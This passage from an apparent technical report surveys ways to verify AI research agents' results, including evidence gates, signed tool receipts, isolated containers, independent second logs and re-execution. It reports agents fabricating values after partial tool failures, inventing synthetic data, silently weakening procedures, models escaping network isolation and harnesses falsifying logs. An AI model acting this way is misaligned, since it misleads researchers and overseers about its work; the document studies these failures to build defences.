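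Code can do part of that job if the developer knows what kinds of claim to expect. *VERITYGATE* (2026), a paper on models that summarise structured data, requires each type of claim to cite a particular type of evidence. For example, a comparison must cite the entry that identifies the winner in that category. The rule exists because models often produced well-formed claims that cited the wrong category of evidence. For the weather stations, a similar rule could require any claim about a mean trend to cite the output of an averaging tool.

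DREAMS also benefits from having only twelve tools that produce results, each with a known job. The rule that only a tool call can create a record is much weaker if an agent can run any code in a shell, because running a script that prints 0.21 is also a tool call.

### A gate that checks the run but not the number

Some gates that require evidence don't test the reported value. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) proposed one gate before a run and another after it.

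Before the run, the agent writes a contract that lists a run identifier, the files the run will produce, and the metrics with their types and permitted ranges. The *approval gate* rejects a contract with missing fields or placeholders such as "TBD". Three agents must also approve the contract, each with a stated confidence of at least 0.7. After the run, the *verification gate* queries MLflow, an open-source program that records machine-learning runs, to check that the run exists, that it has the status "finished", and that the promised files are there. If the contract lists required metrics, the gate also checks that each is within its range.

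Chen tested three set-ups on eight short tasks, running each task once per set-up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With prompts alone, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks but had no verifiable evidence for any of them. Chen counted two false claims with only the verification gate and none with both gates. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the approval gate blocked the eighth.

The test only partly supports Chen's conclusion that the two gates together eliminate false claims. Recording runs in MLflow was optional in the prompt-only set-up, so its score of zero partly reflects missing records. The two "false claims" in the second set-up are cases where the verification gate correctly returned a failure. An approval gate there would have saved the time spent on runs that could not pass. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about whether five or six tasks passed in that set-up. Chen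 argues that one run per task is enough because a record either exists or doesn't, but an agent can behave differently the next time even if the query is deterministic.

The verification gate also never compares the logged metric with the number in the report. One of Chen's opening examples is a report that gives an accuracy of 94.3% when the metrics file contains 76.2%. If the contract allows any accuracy from 0 to 1, that run passes and the report can still give 94.3%. Because the agent's own code writes the metrics to MLflow, a made-up value within the range would also pass.

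### Receipts

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes recording each tool call in a form that software can compare with the agent's answer. The harness runs the tool and writes a receipt before the model receives the output. The receipt contains the tool's name, the number of results, selected facts such as names and prices, and *digests* of the input and output. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file or text, and it changes if the content does. The harness signs the receipt with a key that the model doesn't have.

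The model then labels each claim in its answer with the receipt it relies on, and states whether the claim is a direct observation or an inference. Software looks up the receipt and compares its counts and facts with the claim. A claim that a search found nothing must have a receipt showing zero results. Because every call produces exactly one receipt, the software can also list the calls that the answer leaves out, which would help an auditor find unreported unfavourable runs.

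Basu tested this on 1,800 simulated answers, of which 1,200 contained a planted error. The software detected 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts, but only 78.4% of invented web sources. Comparing two counts is trivial, so the software probably missed wrong counts because it failed to extract the count correctly from the sentence. Basu reports such misreadings with Chinese number formats. Real agents' errors may be harder to detect than planted ones.

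The scheme still depends on the model to label its answers accurately. A model that labels its guesses as observations could get some of them past the check. Between 8% and 15% of answers lacked the labels, and the software treats these as unsupported, which is the safe choice. The software can still detect invented calls and wrong counts without labels.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) uses "receipt" for any link from a statement to evidence that a third party can check against a frozen file. The reader must be able to open the file, so a reference to a private archive doesn't qualify. A citation is only an unverified pointer that the model generates.

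Sánchez, who works at the company Toryx, describes an incident from writing the paper with help from Claude Fable 5. The model produced accurate tables from the result files, but in the same responses it made three unsupported statements about the study. For instance, it misdescribed the purpose of a script and said the study had no test involving long chains of evidence. He noticed inconsistencies and went back to the source documents. A check on the numbers would have passed these responses, because the false statements were in the text around the tables. This single incident doesn't show how often such errors happen, but it is a reason to attach receipts to individual statements, including those without numbers.

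### When a tool returns only part of the data

Grounding checks treat tool outputs as the standard, so they depend on the tools returning the right data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested what agents do when a tool fails. Their 30 tasks used real files, databases, a local web server, a restricted shell and a calculator. In each run, they made one tool call fail in one of nine ways. Every task had a known answer and another way to reach it.

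Four agents attempted each combination of task and compatible fault three times, which gave 2,100 runs with a planned fault. In 118 of these, the agent never made the call that would have failed. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the final answers with the known results and labeled each one *correct*, *fabricated* (it asserted something wrong or unsupported), or an *honest failure* (the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result). "Fabricated" has a wider meaning here than earlier in this report, because it includes real calculations on incomplete data.

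| Fault | If the agent tries again | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Partial again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Fails again | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
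| Login required | Fails again | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program exits with an error | Fails again | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| File or item not found | Fails again | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

The share of fabricated answers ranged from about 6% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 found the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (63% compared with 68%) but fabricated more than three times as often. None of the four models is among the strongest current ones, so the ranking of the faults is more likely to hold for newer agents than the rates are.

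Partial data caused far more fabrication than any other fault. To test whether the content was responsible, Kaynar and colleagues made the same tool call return either a partial result, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data were unavailable. The agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with the partial result, 19.8% with the empty result and 16.0% with the message. They seldom questioned partial or malformed data, repeating the faulty call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites another experiment with a similar pattern, in which agents reported the problem in 91% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error and in 59% when it returned a plausible but wrong value.

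Adding an instruction never to fabricate a value reduced the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%. It did not reduce fabrication when the data was partial (38% before and 40% after), as one would expect if the agent fails to detect that anything is missing.

### A four-stage check on the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues then added a *Monitor*, which checks the final answer in up to four stages:

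- **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values from the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool output.
- **Surface.** If the answer contains no value to check, code asks the agent to restate its result.
- **Recomputation.** If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code calculates it again from the rows the agent retrieved and objects to a mismatch. This happens before the grounding stage can object, so that a correct total doesn't fail merely because no tool printed it.
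- **Drift.** A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks whether the agent has answered a different question.

The grounding stage lets an answer through if it contains at least one real value, even if others are invented. After an objection, the agent may revise its answer and resubmit it once. The Monitor doesn't block the answer outright, so by the standard of the first section the agent can still override the verdict. Kaynar and colleagues chose this design to limit the harm from wrong objections. In an early version that relied on a model to decide whether an answer was fabricated, 39 of 118 objections were to correct answers and 46 were to wrong ones.

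Once an error appears in the log, the second model also reviews every later step before the final answer and can send the agent up to five corrections. The full Monitor therefore combines code with advice from a stronger model. Another set of runs, labelled "code-only", left out the drift stage.

| Set-up | Correct | Fabricated | Fabricated with partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
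| Code-only | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Full Monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |

The code-only version accounts for most of the gain in correct answers and more than half of the fall in fabrication. But the paper defines this version only as the Monitor with the drift stage disabled. The second model may still have reviewed the steps, so the figures may not show what code achieves alone.

With partial data, the code-only version did not reduce fabrication, and the full Monitor reduced it only modestly. A shortened result produces no error message, and the Monitor starts supervising the steps only after an error. The full Monitor never intervened in 224 of its 324 partial-data runs.

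### A correct sum of the wrong rows

In one of these runs, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000, but the true total was $48,750. The tool had returned only half of the rows, and the agent had added those up correctly.

The paper gives only the two totals, so suppose the table had four rows, with revenues of 20,000, 12,000, 9,750 and 7,000. The agent receives only the first two rows and reports a total of 32,000. If it used the calculator, 32,000 appears in a tool output, so the grounding stage accepts the number. The recomputation stage adds the two retrieved rows and also gets 32,000. Both stages use the same incomplete data as the agent, so their agreement provides no evidence about the missing 16,750.

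A row count would expose the error. The harness would query the database for the table's row count, get 4, and compare this with the 2 rows that the agent retrieved. The count must come from a separate query, because counting the retrieved rows would give 2 again. In this experiment, such a query would probably have worked even during the fault, because the fault could not shorten a one-row result. The Monitor contains no such check, so nobody has measured how much it would help.

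The harness also has to count only the rows that the question covers. If the question is about last year's sales, it should count only last year's sales. If the data come from an archive instead of a database that the harness can query, the delivery manifest that Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend would serve the same purpose as the count.

A row count detects only missing rows. In some of the partial-data runs, the fault changed the numbers in a web page's response instead of removing any, so the row count would be correct even though the total was wrong. If the source publishes a digest of its data, comparing it with a digest of the received data would catch this error.

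### The weather stations again

In faults A and B, the report gives a mean trend of 0.23 °C per decade for 24 stations, and in fault C it gives 0.36. The script computed each value, so a search of the outputs finds it, and a reference to the averaging step leads to a record with the same value. The differences appear only when the harness traces that record further back.

| Check | Fault A: four random series | Fault B: four stations dropped | Fault C: Fahrenheit read as Celsius |
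|---|---|---|---|
| The mean occurs in an output | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The mean equals the value in the cited record | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Every series in the mean traces to a download | **Fails** | Passes | Passes |
| The "24" equals the number of series in the mean | Passes | **Fails** | Passes |

Under fault A, the averaging step has 24 parent records. Twenty trace back to a downloaded file, and the other four to a call to a random-number generator. The harness can reject the report without any climate expertise, because the rule only requires every series to begin with a download.

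Under fault B, all the inputs are genuine, but the reported station count of 24 is wrong. If the harness treats that count as a claim with its own source, it finds 20 series in the averaging step and fails the report.

Both checks need a detailed record. If the agent writes one script that downloads the data, fills the gaps, fits the lines and averages the slopes, the harness may record only a single tool call with a single output. The graph then shows no steps between the command and 0.23. One remedy is to make the agent use separate tools for downloading, fitting and averaging, as DREAMS does for its simulations. Another is to have the script save the 24 series it averages, so that the harness can compare their digests with those of the downloaded files. However, the agent would then control what is saved, because it wrote the script.

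Fault C passes every check. Someone who already suspected the units could follow the record to the line of code that reads the files, but nothing in the record shows that 0.36 is wrong.

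## Building the checks into a containerised pipeline

Tracing 0.23 back to 24 downloads works only if the agent cannot change the download log, the files or the program that compares them. A pipeline can prevent this by confining the agent to a container for the analysis and having the harness run every step before and after it.

### One run, from download to release

In faults A and B, the agent's script handled the failed downloads. The harness can instead download all 24 files before the agent starts, compute a digest of each, and stop if any is missing. The digests later show whether anyone changed a file after it arrived. They don't show whether the archive sent the correct data, so this control assumes that it did.

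The harness should also check that each station file contains temperatures, because a file can arrive empty. *Agentic genomics* (Corpas, Guio and Fatumo, 2026) describes a tool that agents use to predict a patient's response to drugs from genetic data. During an audit, someone gave the tool a file with no genetic data, and it returned "all-normal" results with recommended dosages for 51 drugs. Its developers have since fixed this. When Corpas and colleagues gave the current version empty and malformed files, it stopped with an error every time.

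Next, the harness starts the agent's container from a *pinned* image, one identified by digest. A name such as "python:latest" may refer to a different image next month, and a changed library could then change the result even if the agent's code stayed the same. Pinning prevents this, but it is enough only if the image fixes everything that affects the result. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026) describes software that builds containers for researchers' published code notebooks. Of the notebooks without a list of required software, 71.5% ran to the end in these containers, but a specified environment did not guarantee the same output each time.

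Some settings that affect a run are stored outside the container image, and the harness should record them along with the image. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) reports an audit of 17 launches in which nobody had recorded Python's hash seed. The benchmark software used this setting to order some records and to derive some random seeds, so fixing the model server's seed was not enough to make the sequence of tool calls repeatable.

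The agent also must not be able to replace the image undetected. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a benchmark on replicating social science studies, an agent resolved a conflict between software versions by editing a configuration file and rebuilding its own image. The repair was useful, but the original digest no longer described the environment. A harness can allow a rebuild if it records the new digest and restarts the run.

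Inside the container, the agent can read the 24 files but not change them, and it writes its own files to a separate directory. This stops it from overwriting a station record with a "cleaned" version under the same name. The container should hold no other data. In another *ReplicatorBench* run, an agent was translating an analysis from R to Python, and the wrong file was in the directory. The code ran and the log looked valid, but the conclusion was wrong. Read-only access also doesn't ensure that the script uses the files, so it could still average 24 random series.

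The harness also cuts off the network during the analysis, or permits only a short list of addresses. If this isolation holds, the agent cannot download a different version of the data, install a newer library or look up the published answer. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, describes models under test that got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The harness should therefore compare the digests again at the end of the run, even if nothing should have been able to enter the container.

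Ding and colleagues point out that an agent that computed a number and one that only wrote plausible code can leave the same final files. The log distinguishes them. The harness writes it outside the container, so the agent can't delete a failed attempt from it or add a run that never happened to it. This assumes that the harness records everything, and some harnesses don't.

When the agent has finished, the harness stops the container, copies the outputs, computes their digests and makes the copies read-only. Without this freeze, a background process could change a file after it had passed a check. The freeze protects only the files the harness copies, so someone has to list the expected outputs in advance. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes a test system that also records the state of the whole environment before and after a run. The system loads its scoring rules only after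 the run, so that the agents can't tailor their work to them.

A verifier then starts in a second container, from its own image, and reads the frozen files. If it ran in the agent's container, it would have to rely on whatever libraries, cached files and test scripts the agent had left there. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) uses a similar separation for agents that audit research. The auditors can read the code and the record of the run, but they write to their own directory so nobody mistakes their scripts for part of the original work.

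Anyone who uses a separate verifier assumes that it is the right version. *CrossAudit* (2026), which describes an audit system for agents' research, warns that two laboratories with their own copies of a verifier can run different programs without noticing. The system's receipts record which rules, check programs and prompt an audit used, but not the version of the software that applied them. The developers have specified that addition but not yet implemented it.

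Finally, the harness releases the result only if every required check has passed, so a crashed or forgotten check can't count as a success. This catches an error only if the required checks cover it.

### A manifest and a gate

The harness needs a *manifest*, a file that lists what belongs to the run. For the weather stations, it might look like this, with the digests shortened:

```
question:  mean warming trend of 24 stations, in °C per decade
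image:     station-tools@sha256:7be1...
inputs:                        # the agent can read these, not change them
    station_01.csv: sha256:a41c...
    ...
    station_24.csv: sha256:09fe...
settings:  python_hash_seed = 0, random_seed = 17
network:   none
log:       /harness/log        # outside the agent's container
outputs:   report.json, slopes.csv
required_checks: inputs_unchanged, outputs_complete,
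                 every_series_has_a_source, station_count_matches
```

Two short programs use it. The harness runs `stage` before the agent starts, and `release` after freezing the outputs.

```
stage(manifest):
    for each of the 24 stations:
        file = download(station)
        if file is missing, empty or unreadable: STOP
        write digest(file) into manifest.inputs

release(manifest, frozen_outputs, log):
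    if manifest.required_checks is empty: WITHHOLD
    for each check in manifest.required_checks:
        result = run the check in a new container, with a time limit
        if result is not PASS: WITHHOLD
    RELEASE frozen_outputs with their digests
```

The line "if result is not PASS" makes the gate fail closed. A programmer might easily write "if result is FAIL" instead, and the gate would then release the result whenever a check crashed, ran out of time or did not exist, because none of these produces a FAIL.

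In faults A and B, `stage` stops at the first failed download, so the agent never starts and nobody reports 0.23. A person then has to repeat the downloads or approve a study of twenty stations. However, one slow server can also hold up a run that would have been fine.

Staging removes the reason for the two faults, but the agent could still make the same mistakes later. With all 24 files in place, a script might skip four it can't parse, or substitute random values for their data. The last two required checks cover those cases. The gate still releases the 0.36 from fault C.

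### A gate that worked and still released wrong results

In *Structure Before Intelligence*, Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026) tested a gate of this type on two small workflows. One summarised a published table about software for finding genetic variants, and the other simulated epidemics. Each workflow began with a single step and then split into two branches, each with its own result. The test set contained 60 runs, and planted faults affected 55 of their 120 results.

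A mandatory check that failed, crashed or was missing always blocked the result. The policies differed in how they used the optional checks and in what they did after a failure.

| Policy | Correct results released (of 120) | Wrong results released | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every check, stop the whole run at a failure | 48 | 0 | 13.0 |
| Run every check, block only the affected branch | 64 | 0 | 15.5 |
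| Run mandatory checks, repair failures | 83 | 37 | 11.1 |
| Run every check, repair failures | 112 | 0 | 25.2 |
| Choose optional checks by estimated risk, repair failures | 100 | 0 | 19.7 |

The third policy could also run the optional checks, but only when an error measured by a mandatory check reached half the permitted limit, which never happened. The gate worked as specified, but 37 wrong results still got through because no mandatory check detected those faults.

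The zeros in the table are weaker evidence about real errors. Acharya and colleagues designed each fault in one group to trigger at least one optional check, so running every check was bound to detect them. They also added the fourth policy after seeing the first results. The comparison shows how much detection depends on running the relevant check, but not how often a laboratory would have one.

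The last policy estimates the probability *p* that a result is wrong, using the checks so far and the history of the files behind it. Acharya and colleagues set the cost of releasing a wrong result at 150 and the cost of not delivering a correct one at 30. A wrong release incurs both costs, so the expected cost of releasing is (150 + 30)*p*, while withholding costs 30. The gate releases the result if

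180*p* < 30, or *p* < 1/6.

This policy ran 31% fewer optional checks than the policy that ran them all. It is unclear whether the risk estimates helped choose the right checks. When Acharya and colleagues placed about the same number at random, only 3 of the 111 released results were wrong, and 60 runs are too few to distinguish that from zero.

They also let language models choose repairs from a fixed menu and review results before release, but the models could not override the gate. This brought no measurable benefit. The reviewer had little chance to help, since it was prompted to approve results with no unresolved issues and received only such results from the harness.

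### A second log

Developers often protect a log with a *hash chain*, in which each entry contains the digest of the entry before it. Anyone who changes an old entry breaks the links that follow. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed that exact text. Both can reveal later changes to an entry, but not whether the entry was true when the harness wrote it.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with a coding harness called aider. They added a hash chain to its log and made the harness falsify the log while writing it. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

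Logs can also have gaps without any tampering. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply and records neither it nor the rejection. In one set of 28 unmodified runs, 19 logs looked complete but were missing replies, either for this reason or because a call contained an invalid argument.

Dai and colleagues therefore kept a second log outside the harness, at two points the harness cannot avoid, its calls to the model and its actions on the environment. A program then compares the two logs. If an entry appears only in the second log, the harness omitted it, and if it appears only in the harness's log, the harness added a false entry. The program detected 64 of 66 planted changes, each in a separate log, and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. Dai and colleagues had fixed all the program's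 rules before those runs.

Reading the log carefully is a poor substitute for a second log. Claude Sonnet 5 was given altered and unaltered logs from an earlier set of runs that had no second log. It detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered logs. Another model detected 85% of the changes but wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered logs.

For the weather stations, a second log at the network connection would show the four failed downloads even if the harness had left them out. The method assumes that whoever keeps the second log is independent of the harness, since an administrator who controls both can falsify both. The model's provider may be able to supply an outside copy. In the test, the provider's stored record of the calls matched the second log byte for byte.

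Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a log an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen had no such log, and the other three had only a log that the framework itself wrote. Language models did most of the examination by reading source code, but two models from different companies agreed that none of the sixteen qualified.

### Workflow engines and hardware attestation

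The manifest above covers a single analysis script. Larger studies often use a *workflow engine*, a program such as Snakemake or Nextflow that runs many steps in the right order. The researcher declares which files each step reads and writes. The engine can use these declarations to identify which later results depend on a corrected station file, and recompute only those. Acharya and colleagues note that Snakemake can also check properties of a step's output and adjust the remaining steps accordingly. Their own gate also determines which results anyone may use.

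An engine records a step, but the agent may still have written the code that the step runs. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) proposes that physicists turn stable operations into validated, versioned tools that papers can cite and different harnesses can call. An agent would then choose the operation without rewriting it. For the weather stations, one such tool could fit the trend and reject any file that lacks a unit.

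*Hardware attestation* helps a reviewer check whether the laboratory ran the image it names. Some processors can compute a digest of the software they load and sign it with a key built into the chip. A reviewer who checks the signature has to trust the chip's maker, rather than the administrator, about which software started. The reviewer also needs to know which digest to expect. The signature doesn't cover data that the program reads later, unless the signed statement also includes a digest of that data.

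Suppose the laboratory has all of this when fault C occurs. It can then prove that the approved image read 24 unaltered files, ran the recorded script and produced 0.36, but 0.36 is still the wrong answer.

### Galaxy: a record on a public server

Life scientists have run analyses on Galaxy, a public computing platform, for over twenty years. *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure* (Baker, Cain and colleagues, 2026) connects agents to it. The agent requests a tool, and Galaxy runs it in a container on shared computers. Galaxy records every input, tool version, setting and intermediate dataset on its server, where the agent can't edit them. If the agent needs its own code, it has to register the script as a tool with a named container image and declared inputs and outputs.

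To show why a shared record is useful, Baker and colleagues asked 30 agents to plan a replication of the same study of gene activity in bacteria. The agents proposed 18 different pipelines, and 29 of the 30 plans departed from the published method. Three agents then carried out the analysis on a local computer, each departing further from its plan, and left 26 scripts without version numbers. All three reproduced the main finding. But one commonly chosen reference genome lacks a toxin gene that was active in every sample, so using that genome hid the gene's activity.

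Baker and colleagues also built a desktop program, Orbit, whose harness intercepts the agent's shell commands and file operations and either allows them, refuses them or asks the user. They had first tried using the prompt alone to enforce one rule, that the agent must get approval before writing a plan into the notebook. Two open-weight models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, followed the rule in none of 15 runs.

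Another rule covers steps that the agent declares complete too early. In the released version of Orbit, 0.8.0, the harness logs that the corresponding Galaxy job is still running but lets the agent continue, whereas the development version blocks the completion. Baker and colleagues tested this gate in twelve scripted sessions, each run three times. Every refusal was correct, and honest completions recorded in the notebook's standard form were accepted. Because the sessions were scripted, they don't show how an agent might try to get around the gate. The server's record also doesn't yet identify the language model that submitted a job. That information is only in Orbit's local logs.

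Baker and colleagues state that these guarantees apply to "the record rather than the science". In one session, an agent aligned bacterial genes with a tool meant for genes that contain interruptions, which bacterial genes generally lack. Galaxy ran the tool and recorded the run correctly. The researchers noticed the choice in the record and told the agent to use a better tool.

The record was also useful for checking somebody else's work. An earlier demonstration of a research agent had cited a reference set of 5,613 mouse brain cells. When Baker and colleagues repeated it, they found that the agent had followed a software tutorial that included only 1,000 of those cells. The correlation between one gene's predicted and measured activity was 0.09 with the smaller set and 0.26 with the full set. The error was in the description of the data, but the original code ran as intended and gave the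 same predictions when rerun on the same 1,000 cells.

The Galaxy work also shows the limits of containers. The same protein-clustering software produced 73 groups on a local computer and 76 on Galaxy. Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to the software environment or to the way parallel processes break ties. Both runs led to the same biological conclusion, but a gate that required identical groups would have rejected one of them.

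Most of the evidence is case studies by the platform's own developers, who often steered the agents as they worked. The tests of the two rules are narrower, but they test enforcement directly.

### The Audit-Grade Harness

*Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows*, from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, combines many of these controls around a coding agent that works under human supervision. It has four components:

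1. a registry of scientific tools, each in an isolated container with a fixed version;
2. a managed cloud-computing service, so that simulations can run at the resolution the original paper used;
3. a permanent log of every action;
4. a verifier that starts without the agent's conversation history and can use a different model.

The design responds to three failures its developers had catalogued in earlier work. In *research-execution disconnection*, the agent reads the documentation but doesn't apply it in its code. Fault C could arise this way if the agent read that an archive uses Fahrenheit but then wrote a script for Celsius. In *sophisticated fabrication*, an outside source returns an error and the agent produces plausible synthetic data, as in fault A. In *silent degradation*, the agent substitutes a simpler implementation without reporting it, as in fault E, where the script used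 only the first and last years.

The cloud-computing service is the least obvious check among the four components, but it helps because an agent that runs out of computing power has a reason to simplify the work. *Beyond Execution* (2026) examined 30 attempts by agents to reproduce experiments. It classed 53.3% as incomplete and found that in 20% the agent had weakened the procedure without saying so, for example by training a model for fewer steps. Enough computing power removes one reason to do this but doesn't prevent it, so the log and the verifier are still necessary.

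The developers used the harness to reproduce published work in three fields. The first case was a metasurface in-coupler, a finely patterned surface that directs light into an optical device. The second was a simulation of air flow and heat in a data centre, using the original study's mesh and solver settings. The third related the effects of variants in the cancer-risk gene BRCA1 to the structure of its protein, with verification in phases. These case studies can show that the components work together on real problems, but measuring how many errors the harness prevents would require repeated runs with and without each component, as in the experiment by Acharya and colleagues.

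### Safeguards in bioinformatics

*Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* (Ang, Lipovich and colleagues, 2026) reviews peer-reviewed papers on agents that analyse biological data. The published systems already use restricted computing environments, activity logs, automatic checks, links to sources, critic agents and expert review. The review doesn't compare how well these safeguards work, because the systems do very different jobs, but it describes the limits of each. A successful run doesn't show that the study design suited the question. A cited paper may not support every statement that an agent derives from it, and several agents can agree on an interpretation without any biological evidence for it.

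For example, an agent might compare the cells of sick and healthy patients and treat each cell as an independent sample, although thousands of them came from the same person. The program runs normally, and the result looks far more certain than it is. Neither a digest nor a pinned image would reveal the mistake. A check would need a record of which cells came from which patient, and a rule that the statistical test must account for this.

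Several remedies in this field and neighbouring ones are still proposals. Ang and colleagues outline THREAD-Bio, a reporting format that would connect a biological claim with the original question, the data, the agent's decisions, the checks and the people who approved it. Corpas and colleagues propose different levels of validation for research, benchmarked and clinical analyses. Kuznetsov and colleagues want Earth-science archives to publish versioned data with checksums (a common form of digest) and executable instructions for loading the data. For the weather stations, those instructions could convert Fahrenheit correctly.

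Ang and colleagues also point to a risk in automatic repair, which many of these systems offer. Correcting a file path after a crash is harmless, but an agent may also respond to an empty result by lowering a quality threshold, changing the reference genome or choosing a different statistical comparison. If the pipeline keeps only the final successful run, a reader can't tell how many other analyses the agent tried first. The frozen outputs therefore need to include the failed attempts and the settings the agent changed between them.

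## Running the code again and comparing it with the report

A pipeline that keeps the agent's code and data can also use *re-execution*, which means running the submitted code again, outside the agent's control, and comparing the results with the report. What a match shows depends on where the second run starts.

### Three ways to repeat an analysis

The quickest check starts from the files the agent saved. For the weather stations, the verifier runs the script on the saved temperature series and compares the new mean with the reported one. A match shows that this code and these files produce the number, so the agent didn't type it in by hand or copy it wrongly, but it doesn't show where the files came from.

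The verifier can instead discard everything the agent derived, download the station records again from their original sources and run the whole script. A match shows that the code turns the stated data into the reported number, but the code could still do something other than what the report describes.

In a *reimplementation*, someone who hasn't seen the agent's code writes new code from the method described in the report. A match shows that the description is complete enough to follow, and that the result doesn't depend on a quirk of the original script. Reimplementation takes the most work, and a mismatch is hard to interpret, because the agent's code or the new code may be wrong, or the report may omit a detail that matters.

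The table shows the results of applying all three to the five faults, assuming the shortcut in fault E gives 0.26. Bold marks a result that differs from the report.

| Fault | Reported | Rerun on saved files | Rerun from complete sources | New code from the written method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: four random series | 0.23 | 0.23 | **0.20** | **0.20** |
| B: four stations dropped | 0.23 | 0.23 | **0.20** | **0.20** |
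| C: Fahrenheit read as Celsius | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 or **0.20** |
| D: script crashes, value typed in | 0.21 | **No result** | **No result** | **0.20** |
| E: first and last years only | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | **0.20** |

Rerunning the code on saved files reproduces the wrong answers in faults A, B and C. In fault A, the saved files include the four random series, and the script averages them again.

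A rerun from the sources exposes faults A and B only if all 24 downloads succeed. If the same four fail again, the script fills or drops them again. The staging step in the previous section guards against this.

Fault C returns 0.36 however often anyone runs the script. New code gives 0.20 only if its author notices the units.

### Random seeds and tolerances

Averaging 24 slopes uses no random numbers, so a rerun in the same container image should give the same answer, except perhaps in the last digits. Many other scientific programs use random numbers, for example to set the starting state of a neural network. A *random seed* is the number from which a program generates its random sequence, and the same seed in the same software normally gives the same sequence.

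Rerunning the code with the recorded seed tests whether the agent reported that run correctly, while using new seeds tests whether the result depended on luck. An agent that tried twenty seeds and reported the best one would pass the first test but might fail the second.

In fault A, the mean changes slightly with every run if the script neither saves its random series nor fixes a seed. The method in the report has no random step, so this variation gives the verifier a reason to look for one in the code.

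When results vary legitimately, the verifier needs a *tolerance*, the largest difference that still counts as a match. Repeated runs can supply one. Suppose the station report also gives a standard error of 0.026 °C per decade. The script estimates it by repeatedly drawing 24 stations at random, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much their average varies. The verifier runs this script with five new seeds and gets 0.018, 0.019, 0.020, 0.021 and 0.022. The mean is 0.020 and the standard deviation *s* is 0.0016. If the values follow a bell curve, one more run should fall within

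*t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

of that mean 99 times out of 100. Here *n* is the number of runs, and *t* is a factor from Student's *t* distribution that allows for estimating *s* from few runs. For five runs *t* is 4.60, so the tolerance is about 0.008 and the reported 0.026 passes.

If the verifier makes twenty runs and finds the same mean and spread, *t* falls to 2.86 and the tolerance to about 0.005, so the same 0.026 now fails. Too few runs widen the tolerance and let more wrong values pass. The verifier should also choose the rule before seeing how far off the reported value is, because a wide enough tolerance makes any number pass.

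A number within tolerance can still contradict the claim. ABE-Ralph, the auditing system in *Beyond Execution*, reproduces published machine-learning experiments and therefore sets two conditions. Let *m* and *b* be the new scores of the method and of the baseline it should beat, and let *m*\* and *b*\* be the published scores. The result passes if *m* − *b* has the same sign as *m*\* − *b*\*, and

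|*m* − *m*\*| / |*m*\*| ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is a tolerance fixed in advance. Suppose a paper reports 0.80 for its method and 0.79 for the baseline, and the rerun gives 0.79 and 0.80. The method's score has changed by little more than 1%, but the method no longer wins. A relative tolerance like this one suits scores better than quantities near zero, where a tiny difference is a large percentage.

### Runs too expensive to repeat

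Some calculations take days on many processors, and nobody will pay for them twice. The verifier can then repeat a random sample, chosen after the agent has submitted its work so that the agent can't prepare for it. Suppose each of the 24 station analyses took a day, and four used invented data. Redoing six of them from the original sources would include at least one of the four with a probability of

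1 − C(20, 6) / C(24, 6) ≈ 71%,

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Redoing twelve raises this to 95%. Sampling works less well against isolated errors, since six of 24 would include a single bad station only a quarter of the time.

The verifier can also load a saved intermediate state, such as a trained model, and repeat only the final evaluation. This takes much less compute, but the verifier has to assume that the training happened as described.

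Running a smaller version of the whole experiment is riskier. In 4 of the 30 reproduction attempts in *Beyond Execution*, the code ran correctly but the reduced scale reversed the conclusion. In one comparison, simple encoders outperformed U-Net, an image-analysis network, although the original paper had found U-Net to be better. A report on a large experiment may therefore be right even if a smaller rerun disagrees with it.

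### Reading the code as well as running it

A rerun can also confirm a number that was never measured. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues describe a conference submission that reported a success rate of 85.5%, defined as the share of episodes in which the system reached its goal. The evaluation script didn't count episodes but added random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85. Every rerun therefore gives about 85%, and a tolerance based on repeated runs would accept the reported value. To find the problem, someone has to compare the script with the submission's definition of success rate.

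FabScore, the tool they built, therefore reads the code first and runs it only where necessary. A coding agent receives a paper with its code and works in four stages:

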